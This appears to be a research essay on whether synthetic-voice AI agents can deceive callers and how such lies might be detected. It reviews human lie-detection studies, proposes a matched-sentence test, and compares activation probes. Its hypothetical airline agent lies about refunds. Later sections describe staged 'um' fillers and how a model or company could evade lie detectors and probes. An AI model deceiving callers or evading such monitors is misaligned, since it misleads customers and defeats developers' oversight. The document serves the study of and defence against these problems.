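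### Where the effects appear and where they vanish

People's ratings of a voice don't reliably predict what they will do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the friendly voice led more people to choose a false answer, but it lowered the average trust rating for a false statement from 4.9 to 4.4 out of 7. Some participants said it sounded too casual or like a sales pitch. An urgent voice lowered the rating more, from 4.8 to 3.9, while an emotional one raised it slightly, from 5.0 to 5.2.

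Pitch also affects confidence and trust differently. Kirkland and colleagues found that a low voice sounds more confident. But PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money* reports that listeners in experiments preferred higher-pitched speakers as financial partners and sent them more money. They thought people with low voices were more likely to gamble. So if an airline gave its agent a deeper voice to make it sound confident, customers could trust it less with their money.

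Sounding more human doesn't always make a voice more trusted. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which people found a virtual character more trustworthy with a standard synthetic voice than with a neural one.

Voices affected choices mostly when people had little other information. The meals were about equally good, and participants could not check the claims about medicine or the climate. In the experiments on meals and on Mandarin voices, the target option could also stand out because its voice differed from that of the other options. In the repeated investment game, however, each player heard only one voice and, after the first round, could judge their partner by the money returned.

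The copied voice increased trust even though each person heard only one voice, so contrast between voices can't be the whole explanation. The partner with the copied voice asked people to trust a promise, while the partner who said "Hello, it's me" made no claim that a voice could make more believable. A refund call is more like the game with the copied voice, because the caller hears one voice, makes one decision and doesn't see the result until later. The lack of an effect over 20 rounds is therefore weak evidence that a voice won't affect trust in a single call.

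### Recognising a synthetic voice is not recognising a lie

People are fairly good at recognising synthetic speech when they are looking for it. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) used an online game in which players classified clips as real or fake. They were right about 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. Treating "fake" as the answer to detect, that gives

d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) ≈ 0.92

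This is more than four times people's average sensitivity to lies. A program used for comparison was correct more than 94.5% of the time in all conditions.

Players' accuracy on fakes was about the same as in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech had fallen. They had become worse at telling the two apart and more likely to call a recording fake. This suspicion is the opposite of truth bias, and it means that people may not believe a real person who is calling for help. Earlier experiments with less advanced voices had found overall accuracies of 80% and 73%, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024).

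Experience with AI doesn't seem to help people recognize AI voices. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a survey experiment in which 4,100 US adults heard or read scam messages from AI systems and from people. Those who often used AI were no better at identifying the AI voices than those who had never used it.

But recognising a voice as synthetic doesn't show whether its statement is true. Suppose the airline's agent opens every call by saying that it is an AI system. Every caller then knows that the voice is artificial, but this doesn't help them tell the agent with the current policy from the agent that lies about refunds, because both are artificial. If one call in 20 contains a lie, a perfect detector of synthetic speech will also flag the 19 calls that don't.

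Detecting synthetic speech helps when the lie is about who is speaking. If a caller claims to be your daughter, showing that the voice is synthetic exposes the claim as false, or at least gives you a strong reason to call her back. It doesn't show whether an agent that openly speaks for an airline is telling the truth.

Knowing that the speaker is a machine can still change how people behave. Schanke and colleagues cite a field experiment in China in which a voice bot called customers to offer loan renewals. Renewals fell by 79.7% when the bot disclosed that it was a machine. Those customers turned down the offer because a machine was making it. If callers reacted the same way to an airline's agent, they would reject true and false promises alike.

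### Hesitation as a means of deception

An "um" can imply something the speaker never states. If the agent says, "Let me see, um, yes, you get a full refund until Friday", the caller may gather that it has just checked the policy. If the agent already has a policy that rules out refunds, the hesitation helps it deceive the caller by making the lie sound like the result of a search. An agent could also seem candid by hesitating before it praises a cheaper ticket, as though it were reluctant to go against its employer.

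An "um" is not deceptive if a speech model merely copied it from its training recordings, or if it covers a real delay. A company is harder to excuse if it adds fillers to answers its system has already prepared, so that customers will think the system is still considering their case. The model may have no representation of why the "um" is there, but the company knows that the impression is false. The company is then using the voice to deceive the caller, even if everything the voice says about refunds is true.

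The experiments suggest that someone could do this effectively by putting a filler at the start of a sentence. A filler in the middle makes a speaker sound least sure, while one at the start reduces perceived confidence less and was the kind that protected the agent's reputation in the picture game. An agent that said "um" and then stated its promise fluently would sound like a person who had to think for a moment and then remembered.

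Too much hesitation could instead lower trust, since listeners tend to hear doubt as dishonesty. When Zhang and colleagues tested an uncertain voice with frequent pauses, it lowered the average rating in the shopping task from 3.2 to 2.9 out of 7 but made little difference for false information (4.5 against 4.7). One participant said that awkward pauses "suggest hesitation or deception". Jacka and colleagues, whose agent benefited from its hesitations, warn that such cues could undermine people's autonomy in healthcare, education and finance.

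None of these experiments compared how often people accept true and false statements with and without a staged "um". Researchers could play the same refund answers with and without it, half of them true, and ask listeners whether they would rely on each one. A lower d′, which measures how well listeners tell true answers from false ones, would show that the "um" made lies harder to detect and did not just make people more trusting. The answers should come from an agent that can plausibly look things up, because hesitation may seem thoughtful only when the question appears to require thought.

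## Software that listens for lies, and what it could hear in an AI

A staged "um" fools listeners who judge a voice by how sincere it sounds. Software can measure the voice instead, and compare one call with thousands of others. Police departments have bought programs that are supposed to detect lies, and researchers have trained their own on recordings of people they had asked to lie. Nearly all of this software is designed for human voices.

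### How a program learns to hear a lie

Lie-detection software first needs recordings labelled true or false. One of the largest sets is the Columbia X-Cultural Deception Corpus, in which 340 people played a "lying game" in pairs, as Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg describe in *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues*. Each person filled in a 24-question questionnaire about their life and made up false answers to half the questions. A stranger behind a curtain then asked the questions, added follow-ups and judged whether each answer was true. Players had a financial incentive to lie well and to catch lies, according to *Hybrid Acoustic-Lexical Deep Learning Approach for Deception Detection* by Mendels, Levitan and colleagues.

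Software then turns each recording into numbers. The Columbia researchers often used a standard set of 384 measurements of pitch, loudness, voice quality and the balance of high and low frequencies. Software can also use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the recording after training on a lot of other speech. A classifier looks for combinations of these numbers that separate lies from truths.

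The last step is to test the classifier on recordings that weren't used to train it. In her thesis on the same corpus, Levitan divided the speakers into ten groups, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been tested. The classifier was therefore always tested on new speakers, as a phone app would be. But she also expressed each measurement relative to the speaker's own average, which an app could do only after analyzing the speaker's voice for a while.

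### Voice stress analysis

The programs that police departments use are based on a simpler idea. Their makers say that the stress of hiding something causes microtremors, tiny variations in the voice that software can detect. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports a field test of two such products, Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), in an Oklahoma jail. Researchers asked 319 men, all arrested within the previous day, whether they had recently used any of five drugs. Urine tests then showed who had lied. Officials from both companies had approved the questions.

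The programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers, and the institute puts their overall accuracy at about 50%. LVA did better than CVSA, flagging 21% of lies and 5% of truths, while CVSA flagged 8% of lies and 10% of truths. But only about 45 of the men lied, and the researchers used the two programs on different men, so LVA's apparent success is based on only a handful of people. Novices and experts also interpreted the readings differently. In the full report, *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, the correlation between their interpretations ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

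The software did seem to make people more honest. Interviewers told the men that a computer program would detect deceptive answers, and 14% lied, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. The two groups differed in other ways, including interview length, but software that cannot detect lies can still discourage people from lying if they believe it works. This may help explain why the product still sells. Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Voice* reports that California agencies have spent at least hundreds of thousands of dollars on CVSA since 2020.

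### What the Columbia recordings give away

The Columbia results are better than a coin toss, mostly because of what people said. Half of the answers were lies, and Levitan's programs judged each answer together with the replies to follow-up questions.

| What the program used | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Sound | 58.1% |
| Words | 65.0% |
| Sound and words | 66.3% |
| Words and grammar | 69.8% |
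| Sound, words and grammar | 69.4% |
| Human interviewers, for comparison | 56.75% |

With sound alone, the program barely beat the interviewers, who could also hear the words. Adding sound to words raised the score by 1.3 percentage points, but adding it to words and grammar didn't help. When the programs had only the first reply to each question, adding sound to words lowered the score slightly, from 64.4% to 63.5%.

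Levitan found that liars reached higher peaks of pitch and loudness, although their average pitch was no higher. They also said "um" and "uh" more often, whereas DePaulo and colleagues had found no difference across earlier studies. Levitan stresses that these are averages, and that some people's pitch fell when they lied.

Some of the clues in the words came from the questionnaire. Truthful answers contained "no" more often because the true answer to questions such as "Have your parents divorced?" was usually no. As Levitan points out, this pattern may reflect these interviews more than truthful speech in general. In a police interview, a program that had learned to treat "no" as a sign of truthfulness would mistake a guilty suspect's denials for the truth.

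### How familiar speakers and topics inflate scores

Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg report that their program, using only the sound of people's first replies, was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% in the thesis. They trained it on 80% of the replies and tested it on the other 20%, and do not mention keeping all of a speaker's replies in the same set.

Research on detecting depression from speech shows why this matters. A depressed person is depressed in every recording, so a program trained on her voice can get the right answer by recognising her. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) tested several types of program and found that all were substantially less accurate on unfamiliar speakers than on familiar ones.

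Mendels and colleagues cut the interviews into stretches of speech without pauses, which lasted 1.4 seconds on average, so one long lie could supply many of them. Their test set contained exactly a fifth of the stretches, which suggests that they divided the recordings by stretch and not by speaker. If so, the program could have trained on other stretches from the same speaker, or even the same answer, as those it was tested on. Recognising a speaker would not be enough to detect a lie, because everyone in the Columbia game lied half the time, but the program could learn how each person sounds when lying. The table compares these results with Levitan's for new speakers. The 64%, 59% and 66% follow from the precision and recall that Mendels and colleagues report, assuming equal numbers of lies and truths.

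| What the program judged | Speakers apparently not kept apart | New speakers only |
|---|---|---|
| First replies, sound | 75% | 56% |
| Short stretches, sound | 64% | 53% |
| Short stretches, words | 59% | 56% |
| Short stretches, sound and words | 66% | 56% |

Accuracy falls much more for programs that use sound than for those that use words. This would be expected if the programs were relying on recognising familiar speakers, because people are easier to recognise by voice than by vocabulary. But the studies also used different classifiers and rules for labelling the stretches, so the comparison doesn't prove it. Anyone who cites the 75% to sell a voice-based lie detector should still have to show that it works on speakers it hasn't heard before.

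A program can also use a statement's topic or source to guess whether it is a lie. Many researchers have used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fakes came from paid writers. A program can score well on it by telling holidaymakers from paid writers. *SVC 2026* (2026), a recent competition, guards against such shortcuts by having entrants train their programs on four collections of videos and testing the programs on clips from a fifth.

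### A ceiling for words

Even if words give away more than sound, a transcript alone may not be enough to detect lies reliably. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies in written or transcribed statements. Across 3,653 classifiers, they estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% with equal numbers of lies and truths. Trained people who score statements by hand reach 70% or 71%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling at 70–75%. Newer technology has hardly raised accuracy, and large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

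Even 74.4% is probably too high. Only 24% of the classifiers in the review were tested on independent data, and those tests lowered predicted accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. The review also found that when 90% of statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was 83.6%, which is worse than always guessing the more common class. An airline whose agent seldom lies would have the same problem, because most of the agent's statements would be true.

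Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, doubt that text carries usable cues to deception at all. They asked people to write arguments in favour of a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true, so knowing the facts would not help a program detect deception. In German and English, the usual verbal signs of lying correlated negligibly with deception, and programs that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on this one.

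Velutharambath and colleagues argue that much of the earlier success came from the way researchers had collected their data, which would reconcile this result with the 74.4%. But writing an argument on request is an unusual way to lie. It requires no invented memories, so cues that depend on inventing an experience would have had little chance to appear.

Lies about real experiences are also hard to spot because they are mostly true. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, had people write a true account of an event and then rewrite it to gain some advantage, such as a bigger insurance payment. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was still true, and a language model trained to spot the deceptive accounts was right 64% of the time. An airline's AI agent that lies about refunds would probably still tell the truth about the departure time, the gate and the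 price.

### Language models as lie detectors

A model that processes audio might combine words and tone as people do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested this on clips from real trials and on videos of people who had been told to describe acquaintances either honestly or dishonestly.

| System | Trial clips | Acquaintance videos |
|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM, given the sound | 66.9% | 49.1% |
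| The same model, given sound and transcript | 66.1% | 49.4% |
| A smaller network trained on the sound of similar clips | 68.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o, given the transcript and some labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% |

Judging by its scores, MERaLiON gave almost every clip in the acquaintance videos the same label. The trial results look better, but those clips were labeled by verdict, with a guilty verdict counting as a lie. There are only 121 trial clips, and a program may do well on them by picking up how guilty defendants' cases differ from other people's. Giving GPT-4o a written description of the speaker's tone did not help. With randomly chosen examples, its accuracy on the trial clips fell from 71.7% to 67.7%.

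Miah and colleagues also asked text models to explain their verdicts. The models often cited "uh" and "um" as signs of lying, which led them to label at least one honest speaker's statement a lie. They seem to have learned the popular belief that hesitation signals lying from human writing.

Newer models and better theory have not solved the problem. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements of written statements and transcripts from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were 54.6% accurate without help and 54.5% accurate when they could consult the main works on a theory of deception, both almost exactly the human average. The choice of theory did greatly change their bias. They judged 88% of statements true when they consulted truth-default theory, and 32% when they consulted a theory focused on checkable details. Stronger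 models now exist and may do better, but a change in how often a model says "lie" does not by itself show that it has become better at detecting lies.

### What carries over to a synthetic voice

A detector trained on human speech relies on signs of stress and effort, and a speech program doesn't have to produce either when it reads out a false promise. If the airline's agent speaks in a calm preset voice, the detector will probably rate everything the agent says as truthful, including its lies.

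False alarms are just as likely. If a speech model has learned from recordings of nervous people and its voice shakes slightly when it discusses money, the detector may flag every true statement it makes about a refund. The detector may also react to the sound of the synthesiser. The most useful acoustic measurements in Levitan's thesis mostly described the overall spectrum of the sound, which changes with the voice, the microphone and the phone line. The detector's verdict on a voice unlike any in its training data may therefore depend more on the audio technology than on the statement.

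Retraining the detector on synthetic speech would not help with a cascade, because its audio carries no information beyond the text and its timing. Retraining might work for models whose internal states shape their speech, but researchers would need recordings of the model lying, which studies of human lies cannot supply. Loconte and colleagues left deception by language models out of their review, and Miah and colleagues name it as a subject for further work.

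### The matched-sentence test

The great advantage of studying a speech model is that a researcher can ask it the same question 500 times in a day and get fresh, unrehearsed answers in the same voice, which nobody could do with a traveller at customs. The researcher can also erase the conversation each time and change one fact in the instructions between calls.

The researcher can therefore compare a lie and a truth in the same words. Suppose the agent sees a policy that either allows or forbids refunds, and an instruction to tell callers either that they can get one or that they can't.

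| Policy the agent sees | Told to promise a refund | Told to refuse one |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds allowed | "Yes, you can get a refund" is honest | "No, you can't get a refund" is a lie |
| Refunds ruled out | "Yes, you can get a refund" is a lie | "No, you can't get a refund" is honest |

Each sentence is a lie in one row and honest in the other. The researcher takes a measurement such as average pitch and calculates

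effect of lying = ½ × [(false "yes" − true "yes") + (false "no" − true "no")]

The test needs both the "yes" and the "no" sentence. If the "yes" averages 184 hertz when it is a lie and 180 when it is true, lying seems to raise the pitch by 4 hertz. But if the "no" averages 176 hertz when it is a lie and 180 when it is true, the average effect of lying is ½ × (4 − 4) = 0. For both sentences, the pitch was 4 hertz higher when the policy ruled out refunds, perhaps because that policy was worded more sternly.

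Other explanations would remain. In both lying conditions the instruction conflicts with the policy, and that conflict alone might alter the voice. The researcher could add calls in which the agent reads the same sentence aloud as a line from a play, so that it still contradicts the policy but isn't trying to make anyone believe the sentence. She should also ask the agent about refunds without the instruction, in case it took the instruction as news that the policy had changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn about this kind of false but sincere statement.

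The remaining controls are more routine. The agent should use the same voice throughout, hear the same recording of the caller, and see policies of equal length, so that reading time does not affect the delay before it answers. Software should check that the spoken words are identical. A cascade should again take the same test, to expose mistakes in the set-up.

The researcher would need about 360 lies and 360 truths, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the average rise in human liars' pitch (d = 0.21). But recordings about refunds provide evidence only about refunds. The researcher should train a classifier on some topics, such as refunds and baggage, and test it on others, such as hotel bookings. Otherwise it could learn to recognize speech produced under one set of instructions, much as other programs may have learned to recognize familiar speakers.

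Repetition also makes weak cues more useful. If the random variation in each recording is independent, averaging n recordings multiplies d′ by √n. A cue with a d′ of 0.2 allows at most 54% accuracy from one recording, but averaging 100 recordings raises d′ to 2 and the maximum accuracy to 84%. An auditor could use this if the agent told the same lie each time and she had honest recordings for comparison, but a caller who hears the promise only once could not.

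A positive result would mean that something about lying affects how that model's voice sounds under those conditions. It would not show that people can hear the difference, that other models have it, or that it will remain after the next update. The result might not even apply to the same model's other lies, since an agent instructed to lie may sound different from one that lies because training gave it a hidden goal. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag honest mistakes.

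### What else a developer can check

A caller may have little besides the voice to judge by, but a developer has much better evidence, most of which takes less work to use than a matched-sentence test.

In the refund case, a transcript that includes the policy is enough to expose the lie. Transcripts are less useful when the model learned the relevant fact in training. They can also differ from what the caller heard, so someone should compare them with the audio.

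Asking again without the sales instruction can show whether that instruction produced the promise. Records of the agent's actions can show whether it did what it claims. If it says "I've just submitted your refund request" and the airline's system contains no such request, the statement is false, however it sounded. The missing request doesn't show why the agent made the false statement, since a failed connection could have misled it, unless the log also shows that it received an error message before it spoke.

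Measurements of a model's internal states come closest to showing what it represents as true. The table compares the probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested with three detectors of human lies, and shows what each one's results would mean if one statement in 20 were a lie. Where only overall accuracy is available, the calculation uses that figure for both lies and truths.

| Detector | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Chance that a flagged statement is a lie |
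|---|---|---|---|
| Voice stress analysis, jail test | 15% | 8.5% | 8% |
| Sound alone, Columbia recordings | 58% | 42% | 7% |
| Text, average of 3,653 classifiers | 74% | 26% | 13% |
| Probe of a model's activations | 94% | 3% | 62% |

Without any detector, the chance is 5%. The comparison is rough because the first three rows concern people and the last concerns one model's written denials of one hidden goal. A probe may also do worse on lies unlike those its developers used to build it. But the gap is wide enough that a developer with access to the model has little reason to start with its voice. The audio is worth checking for other reasons, such as to catch a tone that makes a doubtful answer sound certain.

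### Training a model to pass the detector

Suppose a developer finds a vocal sign of lying and penalises the model in training whenever a detector flags it. The model can avoid the penalty by lying less or by changing how its lies sound. If false promises still earn it more reward by closing sales, changing the sound is easier because the words can stay the same. The detector would then stop flagging the model, and the developer could mistake this for honesty.

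A company could get the same result without training by generating ten readings of every sentence and playing the one that the detector rates as most sincere. If the detector flags 58% of lies, and its results for the ten readings are independent, it would flag all ten only about 0.4% of the time, so about 99.6% of lies would reach the caller unflagged.

Probes carry a similar risk, since a model trained to pass one may learn to represent the lie in a way that the probe misses. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for checks. The developer can also reward the agent for promises that match the policy and the booking records, because the agent can't raise that score by speaking in a softer voice.
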